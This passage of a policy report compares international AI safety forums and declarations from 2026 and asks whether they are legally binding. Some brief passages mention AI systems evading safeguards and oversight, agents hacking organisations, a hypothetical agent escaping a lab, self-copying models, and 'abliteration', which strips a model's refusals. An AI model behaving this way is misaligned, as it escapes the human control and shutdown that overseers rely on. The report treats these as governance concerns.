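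### GPAI's part in testing

GPAI has no institute of its own that tests frontier models. Its closest practical link to the institutes that do is through tools. The OECD reports that it and the UK's institute were among the hosts of a session on open-source AI safety tools at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where the OECD opened a call for additions to its catalogue of such tools. Singapore's institute ran its joint tests on Moonshot, an open-source toolkit of this kind. Work done in the Network can therefore reach GPAI's wider membership without a formal agreement, if someone submits it to the catalogue and other governments use it.

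Nine of the Network's ten members were among GPAI's 15 founders, and the tenth, Kenya, is not in GPAI. This overlap makes it easy for officials to carry ideas between the two, but it also means the Network brings GPAI's governments almost no new partners.

GPAI's expert centres do rather different work. CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) describes a meeting in Brazil in May 2026, where 75 government representatives and experts from more than 15 countries looked for new project ideas. They focused on AI literacy, international cooperation, control over data, and cultural and linguistic diversity in models. The last topic overlaps with the Network's multilingual tests, but the others do not involve testing models for severe risks.

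### Britain's access to American models

Joint methods are of limited use to an institute that cannot access the newest models. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from others until US authorities judged the models secure. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the policy led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1.

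On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the UK would be able to test the latest models before release. He credited conversations between ministers and technology executives at a recent summit with King Charles III, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit.

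The terms are not public. NDTV Profit describes a policy that required White House approval, while CNA's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, a Reuters story, describes a request to the companies. Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters. Narayan, asked how long the arrangement would last, said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

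The UK coordinates the Network, the United States is a member, and both countries belong to GPAI. Yet the UK seems to have regained access for pre-release testing by lobbying the American government directly, and neither body is known to have a rule that would have obliged the United States to allow it. For this kind of testing, a good relationship with the American government currently matters more than membership of either body.

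### Political discussion at the United Nations

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every UN member state. Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI and co-led the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, explains that the scientific panel gathers evidence, which governments in the Dialogue are supposed to use to guide policymakers.

She compares this with the 1944 founding of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, which replaced a patchwork of national rules with a common framework. The comparison is generous to the Dialogue, which is a periodic meeting, whereas ICAO is a permanent agency that sets technical standards.

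GPAI is linked to the Dialogue through shared members. Its 47 countries make up about a quarter of the UN's membership. They could prepare a common position before a session, as regional groups do, but GPAI's published declarations contain no request to do so.

The UN Security Council held a meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. The Council deals with threats to international peace, so it is well suited to discussing AI in conflict, or an attack that one state blames on another's systems. Seven of its 15 members in 2026 also belong to GPAI, but GPAI has no formal role there. Any of the five permanent members, which include China and Russia, can veto a resolution.

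### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China announced their own dialogue two days later, in separate statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November 2026. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and put the exchange in November. The statements match in substance, with both governments agreeing to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

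On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel would let each government alert the other directly to serious incidents.

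Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. It is not clear whether the dialogue had met by then. New American limits on remote access to advanced chips were straining relations. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes a consultant, George Chen, who thought farm trade would be easier to advance than AI.

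The United States and China now say they want to discuss subjects that the wider forums have struggled with. In Seoul, China did not join the ministers' statement that addressed models evading human oversight. It can discuss the same problem in a private dialogue without endorsing anyone else's text, but other countries may learn little about what the two sides say. GPAI has no part in the dialogue, and the United States is the only GPAI member involved.

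### Who belongs where

The table compares the main forums for the United States, China, the UK, the EU, India, Singapore and Kenya. It leaves out the scientific efforts because their authors are individual experts who do not speak for governments.

| | GPAI | The Network | UN Global Dialogue | UN Security Council, 2026 | US-China dialogue | New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
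| United States | Member | Member | UN member | Permanent member | Yes | Endorsed |
| China | No | No | UN member | Permanent member | Yes | Endorsed |
| United Kingdom | Member | Member and coordinator | UN member | Permanent member | No | Endorsed |
| European Union | Member | Member | UN observer | No seat | No | Endorsed |
| India | Member | No | UN member | No seat | No | Endorsed as host |
| Singapore | Member; co-chair in 2026 | Member | UN member | No seat | No | Endorsed |
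| Kenya | No | Member | UN member | No seat | No | Endorsed |

The United States is the only country with a place in all six forums. China is not in GPAI or the Network, where governments work together on tools and tests. It does take part in the UN, the summits and the bilateral dialogue, which are mainly for discussion.

India is not in the Network, although Network members tested models in Hindi and Telugu. Kenya is in the Network but not GPAI, while Senegal and Egypt are in GPAI but not the Network. No African country belongs to both, so an African government that wanted both GPAI's policy advice and the Network's testing experience would need to get at least one of them from its neighbours.

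Although Singapore is a small state, it led joint tests, hosted the scientists who wrote the Consensus and co-chairs GPAI. It has a capable institute and funds the work, which few states of its size could do.

### Do the forums duplicate each other?

The argument that international efforts duplicate each other is strongest for scientific assessment. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's assessment both summarise what researchers know about AI's effects, and a report on AI safety from the Global South is forthcoming. Finlay, who supports all of this work, writes that such efforts "have been largely moving in isolation". Many leading experts could end up reviewing the same studies several times for different governments.

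Some repetition in this work is useful. If separate groups of scientists reach the same conclusion, a government has more reason to believe it, and a country that distrusts a report paid for by the UK may accept one from the UN. The benefit shrinks if the groups rely on the same authors and sources.

Principles are another area of overlap, because the OECD, UNESCO and the G20 have each endorsed a set. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, now wants "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI and plans to make this the main focus of the UK's G20 presidency, according to LBC. Working through the G20 would involve China and India as well as the United States. Unless the new standards are much more specific than the existing ones, or replace some of them, they will only add another set for governments to cite.

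Several governments and bodies are also working on AI incidents. The OECD's monitor collects public reports of them. OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann wants more sharing of information about failures and near misses, and Digital Watch says this might develop into an international response centre. According to CNA, Trump's AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must report security incidents with their models. The US-China channel is for warnings between the two governments.

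These arrangements overlap less than their descriptions suggest because they handle different information. A confidential channel is for urgent warnings, such as telling Beijing overnight that an agent has escaped from an American laboratory. A public monitor helps regulators, in Nairobi for example, learn from last year's accidents. But there is no published procedure for passing information from one arrangement to another, even after an emergency is over.

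### Do they divide the work?

The forums do fairly different things. The Network's members run models and write testing guidance, while GPAI produces policy tools and databases. The scientific groups summarise research, the UN gives every government a chance to speak, and the US-China dialogue is for the two countries with the strongest AI developers.

Countries also work together on AI safety through regional bodies. Malaysia promoted an AI safety network for Southeast Asia when it chaired ASEAN, the regional association, in 2025. Its minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told the February 2026 session that online fraud, scams and deepfakes were already harming people in the region, according to Digital Watch. He wanted an institution that would survive changes of government and have the means to enforce standards. A regional group may give fraud, scams and deepfakes more attention than a forum where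 most members are worried about biological weapons.

But nobody assigned these roles. Each forum took up what its members wanted and had the resources to do, and the division of work between them changes. The Network publishes guidance that resembles the OECD's work on trustworthy AI, while GPAI's members have planned projects on the safety of generative AI. American officials may soon discuss the same testing methods with China and in the Network, without either group knowing what the other has agreed.

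In a planned division of labour, one body would use what another has finished. The clearest example is at the UN, where the panel's assessment goes to governments in the Dialogue. The open-source catalogue could become another. There is little public evidence of this in GPAI's own programme. None of the projects its co-chairs listed in February 2026 is described as using the Network's test results or the International AI Safety Report.

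The forums' products therefore differ more than they overlap, although no shared plan divides the work. The gaps between them are a more serious weakness than duplication. No forum that includes both the United States and China runs joint tests of frontier models, and none can guarantee a testing institute access to a model whose home government wants to withhold it. GPAI could use its secretariat and wide membership to help more governments apply other bodies' results, but its members would first have to agree by consensus to add this to the programme.

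## Texts signed by smaller groups of governments and companies

In autumn 2026, three groups of governments published texts on AI safety or security without waiting for a summit or for GPAI's consensus. Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. France gathered signatures from governments and companies for the Paris Call on 9 November, and the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November.

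### The trade between breadth and content

A coalition accepts fewer signatures in return for stronger commitments, but these apply only to the governments and companies that sign.

For frontier AI, the size of that loss depends mostly on which governments and companies don't sign. A text signed by the United States, China and their leading developers would cover most frontier models with only a few signatures, while a text signed by fifty countries without a frontier developer might cover none. Their absence also makes promises harder for signatories to keep, because a company that delays a release for outside testing loses time to any competitor that never agreed to test.

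Supporters of a coalition can reply that the first signatories set an expectation that others later find awkward to ignore. That is one reason to leave a text open for new signatures, as the September and Paris calls both were.

### The incidents behind the calls

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the full text of the Call for Control. It mentions that AI systems have recently evaded safeguards and carried out break-ins, but does not name a model, a company or a date.

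Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, gave a slightly different reason for the initiative, saying it responded to concerns that AI companies' own representatives had expressed about increasingly capable systems, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes similar events as the background to the Paris Call, in which AI agents tried, sometimes successfully, to hack businesses and governments.

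### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The Call is short and makes three demands, each addressed to a different group.

Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution.

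"Mandatory" is the strongest word in the text, but it is unclear who would require the testing. The leaders demanded that companies include mandatory testing in their own protocols, and did not promise to legislate. A company can later drop a requirement it sets for itself, whereas a law would apply whether or not the company agreed.

The proposed institution would have three functions. It would set standards so that tests in different countries measured the same thing. It would let outsiders verify whether developers or states were doing what they claimed. It would also convene states when a model crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that governments had agreed in advance to treat as a warning.

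Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The comparison reflects the ambition but understates the practical difficulty, because nuclear material is hard to produce and move, while anyone who has a model's weights can copy them like any other file. The leaders wrote only that the institution should "enable" verification, so it might not have its own inspectors.

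The third function depends on thresholds like those ministers planned at Seoul, which do not yet exist. The Call does not propose any, as Hindustan Times points out, and it does not specify who would decide that a model had crossed one.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the proposal the same day. He had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats five days earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). His support gives the idea some standing at the UN, but he cannot create the institution without the member states.

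In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the US government to enforce existing European law and laws against computer attacks, and to make developers liable. He thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end irresponsible behaviour.

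He is probably right that enforcement would be faster, and the Call has no timetable. But the two approaches are compatible. Better enforcement in Brussels and Washington would also do little to give other governments the means to evaluate models themselves, which is part of the Call's second demand.

### Who signed in September

The launch list has 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission, including two from Finland, whose president and prime minister both signed. Most signatories are heads of state or government, but foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The EU's member states approved the Paris statement of 2025, but Ursula von der Leyen's signature as president of the Commission does not show that they had approved this text.

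Accounts differ on whether France signed the Call for Control. It is not on the launch list, though it may have signed later, and Hindustan Times reports that France, Britain, the United States and China were all missing. The disagreement may come from the Paris Call, in which France and its co-signatories cite the Call for Control as part of the groundwork.

The signatories include countries with capable AI companies, such as Canada and Germany, but not the two countries where most frontier developers are based. So the leaders were mostly making demands of companies that other governments regulate.

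### From Evian to the Paris Call

France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and political leaders met the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June. ABC Color describes the November meeting in Paris as a continuation of those contacts. The Paris signatories list "the G7 Evian AI meeting" among the efforts they were building on.

The G7 had not concentrated on extreme risk until then. *¡El G7 no debe acelerar sino asegurar la IA!*, an opinion piece from TV BUS, complains that before Evian the group's digital ministers wanted both to make AI safe and to speed up its adoption, and discussed its dangers mainly in terms of children and the environment. The author was campaigning for stricter rules, so this may not be a balanced summary of what the ministers said.

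The signatories of the Paris Call credit Evian, the G7's Hiroshima Process, the companies' safety commitments at Seoul, the September meeting of the UN Security Council and the Call for Control. They do not mention the summit declarations from Paris and New Delhi, or GPAI, although the OECD took part in the meeting.

### What the Paris Call contains

The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories made three broad commitments, on evaluation, responsibility and information sharing. The table groups the specific promises by who made them and quotes the words that limit each one.

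| Subject | Who | Main wording | Qualifiers and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluating models and managing risk | Policymakers, researchers and developers | "Committed to establishing" | "Building on existing frameworks" |
| Published findings | All signatories | "Agree to publish" | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Shared public repository | All signatories | "Creating" | Lists only what it "could" contain |
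| Compliance with safety standards | All signatories | "Commit to ensure strict compliance" | Only standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" |
| Responsibility for large-scale damage | Policymakers | "Recognize the need" | Does not promise legislation |
| Disclosure of capabilities, limitations and risks | Developers | "Commit to disclose" | Only "known" risks |
| Independent evaluation | Developers | "Commit" to "support" | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"; "as appropriate"; "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" |
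| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | "Commit to implement" | Operations "within their control" |
| Internal governance | Developers | "Committed to working on" | Sets no standard for the result |
| Incident reporting | All signatories | "Recognize the value of strengthening" | "Existing" arrangements; "serious" incidents |
| New mechanism for cooperation on incidents | All signatories | "Recognize the value" of "exploring" | "Exploring whether" it "would help" |
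| Whistleblower channels | Policymakers | "Commit to offer" | Concerns about "systemic risks", on "reasonable grounds" |

The common framework is meant to lead to shared technical standards, tools and methods for testing models for dangerous misuse and loss of control. The signatories recognise that the Network can help make results comparable, but they don't give it a task. They could hardly do so, since only two of the six governments that other sources confirm as signatories, Canada and France, belong to it.

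Publishing results in one format would make it easier for a government without a testing institute to compare models. The signatories do not explain who decides which findings are sensitive. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report on how a model helped with a biological weapon could be dangerous. But a developer might also withhold an embarrassing result by calling it sensitive.

The promise on shutdown mechanisms is one of the firmest. Developers commit to having ways to stop a model, including during training and internal use. The Seoul ministers had left that stage out of their own role in risk frameworks. The commitment covers only models "within their control", which excludes copies that other people have downloaded and run. The examples in the text are "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns", so something less than switching a model off could count as a fail-safe. The signatories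 also did not specify when a developer should use one.

A separate, weaker passage covers downloadable models. In it, developers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique for altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They also acknowledge the importance of addressing this risk while preserving the benefits of open models, but they do not commit to any particular measure.

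The sentence on "strict compliance" is probably weaker than it sounds. It depends on standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so it adds little in a country that has no such standards for frontier models. It also lets countries set different standards.

The signatories say they are committed to sharing information about incidents, but their detailed wording is much more tentative. They see value in strengthening existing arrangements, agreeing how to classify incidents, and passing on early signs of serious harm. They have not agreed to create a new mechanism, or even that one would be useful. Governments were firmer about whistleblowers and committed to offer confidential channels that employees and others can use without fear of legal or professional retaliation.

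Press accounts left out some of this caution. Policymakers had only recognised the need to clarify responsibility for large-scale damage, including across borders, but ABC Color reported that they had committed to doing so.

### Six governments or nine?

Official lists of the Paris Call's signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and says all nine signed on 9 November.

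The three extra countries may have joined late, since the Dutch page is slightly newer and Canada's has a note that its list is still "being updated". But all three took part in the meeting, and the Dutch list consists of France and every participating country except the United States, which sent its Treasury secretary. Whoever compiled the Dutch list may have mistaken participants for signatories.

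News reports support the lower number. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) still reported six governments on the evening of 10 November, several hours after the Dutch page appeared. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) says that Downing Street confirmed Andy Burnham's participation, while Finland's president confirmed his country's support for the declaration. It also reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. This is consistent with Japan attending but not signing, though it is weak evidence. Six is the safer count until the UK, Japan or Sierra Leone confirms that it signed.

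Canada lists ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. ABC Color's *Macron pide prohibir "ciertos usos" de la IA que pongan en riesgo* (2026) and Stanciuc also give ten. The Dutch list has nine because it omits Sakana AI. This looks like another mistake in that list, since it would be odd for a Japanese company to drop out just as Japan joined. Some reports give seven, which is the number of companies whose executives attended the meeting.

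Canada also names four civil society signatories that are not on the Dutch list: LawZero (led by Yoshua Bengio), SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri.

The wording also differs. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version, the participants call for urgent results on "verification" as well as transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Canada's version does not include the word. Canada posted its text nearly an hour before the French presidency did, so it may have used an earlier draft. The difference is small because verification appears only in the introduction, not in the detailed promises.

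The Paris Call can also be confused with a separate charter on children and AI, planned for the Paris Peace Forum the next day. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies due to sign the charter, and that Macron expected them to accept audits before children could use their models. The Paris Call does not include those audits.

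### CeSIA's criticism

Stanciuc reports that the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), an independent think tank concerned with major risks from AI, thinks the Paris Call "lacks teeth". Stanciuc's article also stresses that there are no shared limits on risk. Earlier in the year, CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* had also dismissed the New Delhi summit's declaration, which more than 80 countries backed, as "zero constraint".

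No voluntary declaration could meet CeSIA's standard, however well drafted. In September 2025, its director, Charbel Segerie, helped launch an appeal for a binding international agreement on "red lines" that AI must never cross. More than 200 people and 70 organisations signed it, according to ABC Color's *Premios Nobel y científicos piden una institución internacional para poner límites* (2025). They wanted developers to have to prove that a system was safe before selling it, as the makers of medicines must.

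The criticism of the missing limits is fair even by a lower standard, though. The signatories could have kept the promise voluntary and still written, for instance, that a developer should pause a model that copies itself without permission, a behaviour ministers had described at Seoul. Instead, each company can decide what level of risk would justify using its shutdown mechanism.

Neither the French government nor the companies seem to have replied publicly, but Macron's statements at the time of the meeting suggest how he might defend the text. He said that he had obtained commitments from everyone on the three priorities, and he told the newspaper Les Echos that France was helping to create the beginnings of frontier AI regulation. He planned to promote European rules and press the United States, Canada and others to follow. The Paris Call may prove to be a useful first step if European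 rules with clear limits come later, but CeSIA's objection will be harder to answer if they don't.

### The San Francisco Declaration

The San Francisco Declaration has ten signatories, all governments: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025.

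Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text, in which security mostly means protecting technology and infrastructure from other people. The signatories want to protect sensitive technologies, including software, materials and knowledge, that would give "hostile actors" a military, intelligence or economic advantage if they stole or acquired them. They also want to protect critical infrastructure, such as the ports, energy systems and communications networks that AI supply chains need.

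If someone stole a frontier model, the Paris signatories would therefore worry about what anyone could do with it and whether people could still control it, while the San Francisco signatories would mainly worry about who had it. If a model escaped from a test without any foreign involvement, it would be the kind of "AI control" incident that the Paris signatories want to share information about, but it would fall largely outside the San Francisco Declaration unless it damaged infrastructure or caused a leak. The San Francisco Declaration uses "control" to mean an adversary's control of technology or infrastructure.

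The signatories also use Trump's term "super intelligence", which the US government adopted after an executive order, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. According to a footnote, the term means artificial intelligence for some participants.

The declaration contains few specific promises. The signatories agree on definitions, call protection a "shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five groups, covering pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure hubs, and security and resilience. The declaration does not mention model weights, but the security and resilience group could work on protecting them, which would also serve the aims of the Paris Call.

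More governments may have joined since. The EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands became members of Pax Silica in June, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), but did not sign the agreement in November. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later. No public source confirms that they did.

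China objected to the approach. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry's Mao Ning as opposing ideological divisions and closed, exclusive groups in AI. When Pax Silica launched, the State Department said the aim was not to isolate any one country. But a group formed to keep technology from hostile actors cannot easily include China, the country several members most want to keep it from. The United States was preparing to discuss AI incidents with China that same week, so it evidently thought it could protect supply chains and hold safety talks at the same time.

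None of the Paris Call's six confirmed signatories signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the declaration after endorsing the Call for Control, which suggests that the two meanings of security are compatible. The United States has so far joined only the coalition concerned with adversaries.

### Did the smaller groups obtain stronger wording?

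The table compares the two safety calls with two earlier texts that had wider support.

| | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 27 countries and the EU | 87 countries and the EU | 20 countries and the Commission's president | 6 confirmed countries |
| Company signatories | None | None | None | 10 |
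| Severe risks | Chemical and biological weapons; evasion of oversight | None | Unauthorised access; development outpacing control | Cyberattacks; weapons of mass destruction; loss of control |
| Independent evaluation | A growing government role in promoting it | Absent | Demanded, alongside "mandatory" testing | Supported "where appropriate" |
| Capability thresholds | A plan to identify them | Absent | Assumed, but not defined | Absent |

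Both calls are clearly stronger on safety than the New Delhi declaration. The Paris Call is also worded more firmly on safety than the Seoul ministers' statement, since its signatories made commitments on evaluations, shutdown mechanisms and whistleblowers.

The Seoul ministers described the dangers more precisely than the Paris Call does, even though they represented more than four times as many countries as the Call has confirmed. That level of detail evidently does not require a small group.

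The Call for Control also has more than three times as many countries behind it as the Paris Call, yet it demands independent evaluation without the qualifier "where appropriate". The most likely explanation is that companies signed only the Paris Call, since it is easier for leaders to demand outside testing than for a developer to promise it. The drafts are not public, so a government may have asked for the Paris Call's qualifiers. But developers have the most to gain from the phrase "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which could allow them to carry on as before.

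The Paris Call may still be the more useful of the two, because a qualified promise from OpenAI or Anthropic could change more than an unqualified demand that neither company has accepted. The companies' participation is also new, since only governments and international organisations endorsed the summit declarations.

However, many major governments and companies did not sign in Paris. Of the ten companies that met leaders at Bletchley Park in 2023, only Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI did. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer. France went ahead without the United States, China and most of the countries that had signed in New Delhi. It obtained firmer promises on several points, but no limit on what a developer may build or release.

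## Whether any of these texts is legally binding

Governments and companies used the word "commit" repeatedly in the Paris Call, but a government can commit itself politically without accepting a legal obligation. If it breaks a political commitment, other governments can complain and may trust it less, whereas breaking a treaty violates international law. The other parties to the treaty can demand that the government stop and repair the damage, but they can take it to an international court only if it has accepted that court's jurisdiction.

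None of the summit declarations, the GPAI declarations or the texts from smaller groups in autumn 2026 appears to be a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, has produced a treaty on AI, but it has not taken effect because too few governments have ratified it.

### The legal test

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the main rules on how states make treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. The United States and France have not joined the convention, but courts generally treat this definition as customary law, which applies to countries whether or not they have signed a treaty.

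The summit texts are in writing and states agreed to them, so whether they are binding depends on whether international law governs them. It does if the governments intended to create legal rights and duties. Governments rarely state that intention outright, so lawyers infer it from the wording and the circumstances, and no single sign is decisive. Treaties usually use "shall" where political texts use "will" or "should". Treaties also tend to end with clauses on ratification, entry into force, withdrawal and disputes.

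The person who signs must also have authority to bind the state. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (Overheid.nl, *Verdrag van Wenen inzake het verdragenrecht*, 1969), a representative normally needs "full powers", a document in which the government authorises them to act for it. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers don't need one. A minister for science or digital affairs usually does, unless the governments concerned have shown they are willing to do without the document. GPAI's ministers mostly come from such departments, so their agreement alone would be a weak basis for a treaty. The leaders who signed the Paris Call could have bound their countries by signing, but only if they had meant the text to be binding.

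### Minutes that turned out to be binding

The hard case is the International Court of Justice's *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994). The two states disagreed about the Hawar islands, two shoals and their maritime boundary, and the king of Saudi Arabia had been mediating since 1976. In letters of December 1987, both accepted that the Court should decide the whole dispute, but a joint committee then failed to agree on the question to put to it.

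In December 1990, during a Gulf summit in Doha, the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed a short document headed "Minutes". The ministers reaffirmed what Qatar and Bahrain had agreed earlier and gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to find a solution. After that, the two states could go to the Court, using a formula that Bahrain had proposed and Qatar now accepted.

The mediation failed, and Qatar filed a case in July 1991. Bahrain argued that the Minutes were only a record of talks. Its foreign minister said he had never thought he was committing his country to a binding agreement. He added that Bahrain's constitution would not have let him, because treaties about its territory took effect only once enacted as law. Bahrain also pointed out that Qatar had waited six months before applying to register the Minutes with the United Nations, as the UN Charter requires for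 treaties.

The Court found against Bahrain by 15 votes to 1. It looked at the terms of the Minutes and the circumstances in which the ministers had drawn them up. The ministers had listed commitments that their governments accepted, some of which applied immediately, and so had done more than summarise a discussion. The Court saw no need to ask what the Bahraini minister had privately intended. Having signed such a text, he could not later describe it as a political understanding. Late registration did not affect the text's validity either.

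Under the judgment, an informal document can bind a state if its promises are definite enough, but not every signed communiqué is a treaty. The Court relied on its 1978 decision in a dispute between Greece and Turkey. In that case, it accepted that a joint communiqué could be a binding agreement, but found that the one at issue did not commit the two countries to go to court.

### The Bletchley Declaration and GPAI's consensus

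By that standard the Bletchley Declaration is not a treaty. The governments recorded shared beliefs and resolved to cooperate, but they promised each other nothing definite enough for a court to enforce, and they would act on frontier risks only "as appropriate". The Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds is more specific, but by describing it as an ambition they clearly avoided an obligation.

GPAI's consensus of July 2024 is a closer case because ministers made decisions in it about how to run the partnership. But they did so under the OECD's existing rules, without making a new agreement between states. According to GPAI's concept note, the partnership operates under the OECD's rules of procedure. OECD rules also cover its financing, so members did not need a memorandum or "any new form of agreement" for that purpose. Silence also counted as approval of the note, which would be unusual for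 a treaty.

The letters that a new GPAI member exchanges with the OECD may be more binding than anything in the ministers' declarations. Qatar and Bahrain, for example, both accepted that the letters they exchanged in 1987 were a binding agreement. Whether the GPAI letters are binding depends on their wording, and they would concern membership and fees, not the safety of AI systems. The agreement that established the China-led World AI Cooperation Organisation is probably a treaty, but a treaty can create an institution without requiring anyone to make AI safer.

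### The Paris Call and its company signatories

The Paris Call is harder to classify. Presidents and prime ministers, who do not need full powers to conclude a treaty, signed it and used "commit" for some fairly specific acts, such as offering confidential channels to whistleblowers. It has no clauses on ratification or entry into force, but neither did the 1990 Minutes.

Other signs point to a political text. The Government of the Netherlands files it under "diplomatic statement". Most of the promises leave each signatory to decide what to do and when. The promise to whistleblowers comes closest to a legal obligation, but it has no deadline, and a government might meet it with a channel that already exists. Governments and companies also make several of the commitments jointly. One is "we commit to ensure strict compliance" with safety standards. The companies cannot be taking on treaty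 obligations, so the sentence makes most sense as a political promise by all of them. A court would probably read it the same way. The governments could have removed any doubt by stating that the text creates no legal obligations, but they did not.

A company's signature on a document does not by itself determine whether the document is a treaty. Governments could make a treaty in one part of a document and record companies' promises in another, but the companies would not be parties to the treaty. In a 1952 case between the United Kingdom and Iran, Britain argued that an oil concession Iran had signed with a British company was also a treaty between the two countries. The International Court of Justice held that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign corporation.

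A developer that advertised its safety commitments and ignored them might still face a claim under national law, since many countries forbid businesses to mislead consumers. On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately, alleging that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Those cases predate the Paris Call and were still undecided in late November. If the states win, companies will have a stronger reason to be careful about their safety promises.

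### What the OECD can and cannot require

The OECD can make binding rules but chose not to do so for AI. Article 5 of its founding convention, signed in 1960, lets it take Decisions, which bind its members, and make Recommendations, which are not legally binding. The AI Principles are a Recommendation, so countries that adhere to them are politically expected to do their best to carry them out.

A Decision can be useful without setting technical limits. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies are voluntary for the companies, but a Decision obliges the adhering governments to set up national contact points that handle complaints about the companies. A Decision on AI could, for example, require each country to have an office for incident reports while leaving the safety standards voluntary.

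GPAI's ministers could not adopt such a Decision. Their Council is separate from the OECD Council, which adopts the OECD's legal instruments. The concept note does not give GPAI's Plenary power to make binding rules. An OECD Decision would also not automatically apply to GPAI members outside the OECD.

Joining GPAI does not make the Recommendation binding either. At the time of the merger, every member had adhered either to the Recommendation or to principles that GPAI's terms of reference copied from it word for word. A member that ignored these principles would fail to meet a condition of membership, and the other members could raise this with it, but it would not be breaking a treaty.

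### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is clearly legally binding. Nearly every article uses "shall", and the text includes clauses on ratification, entry into force and withdrawal (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia, took part in the negotiations.

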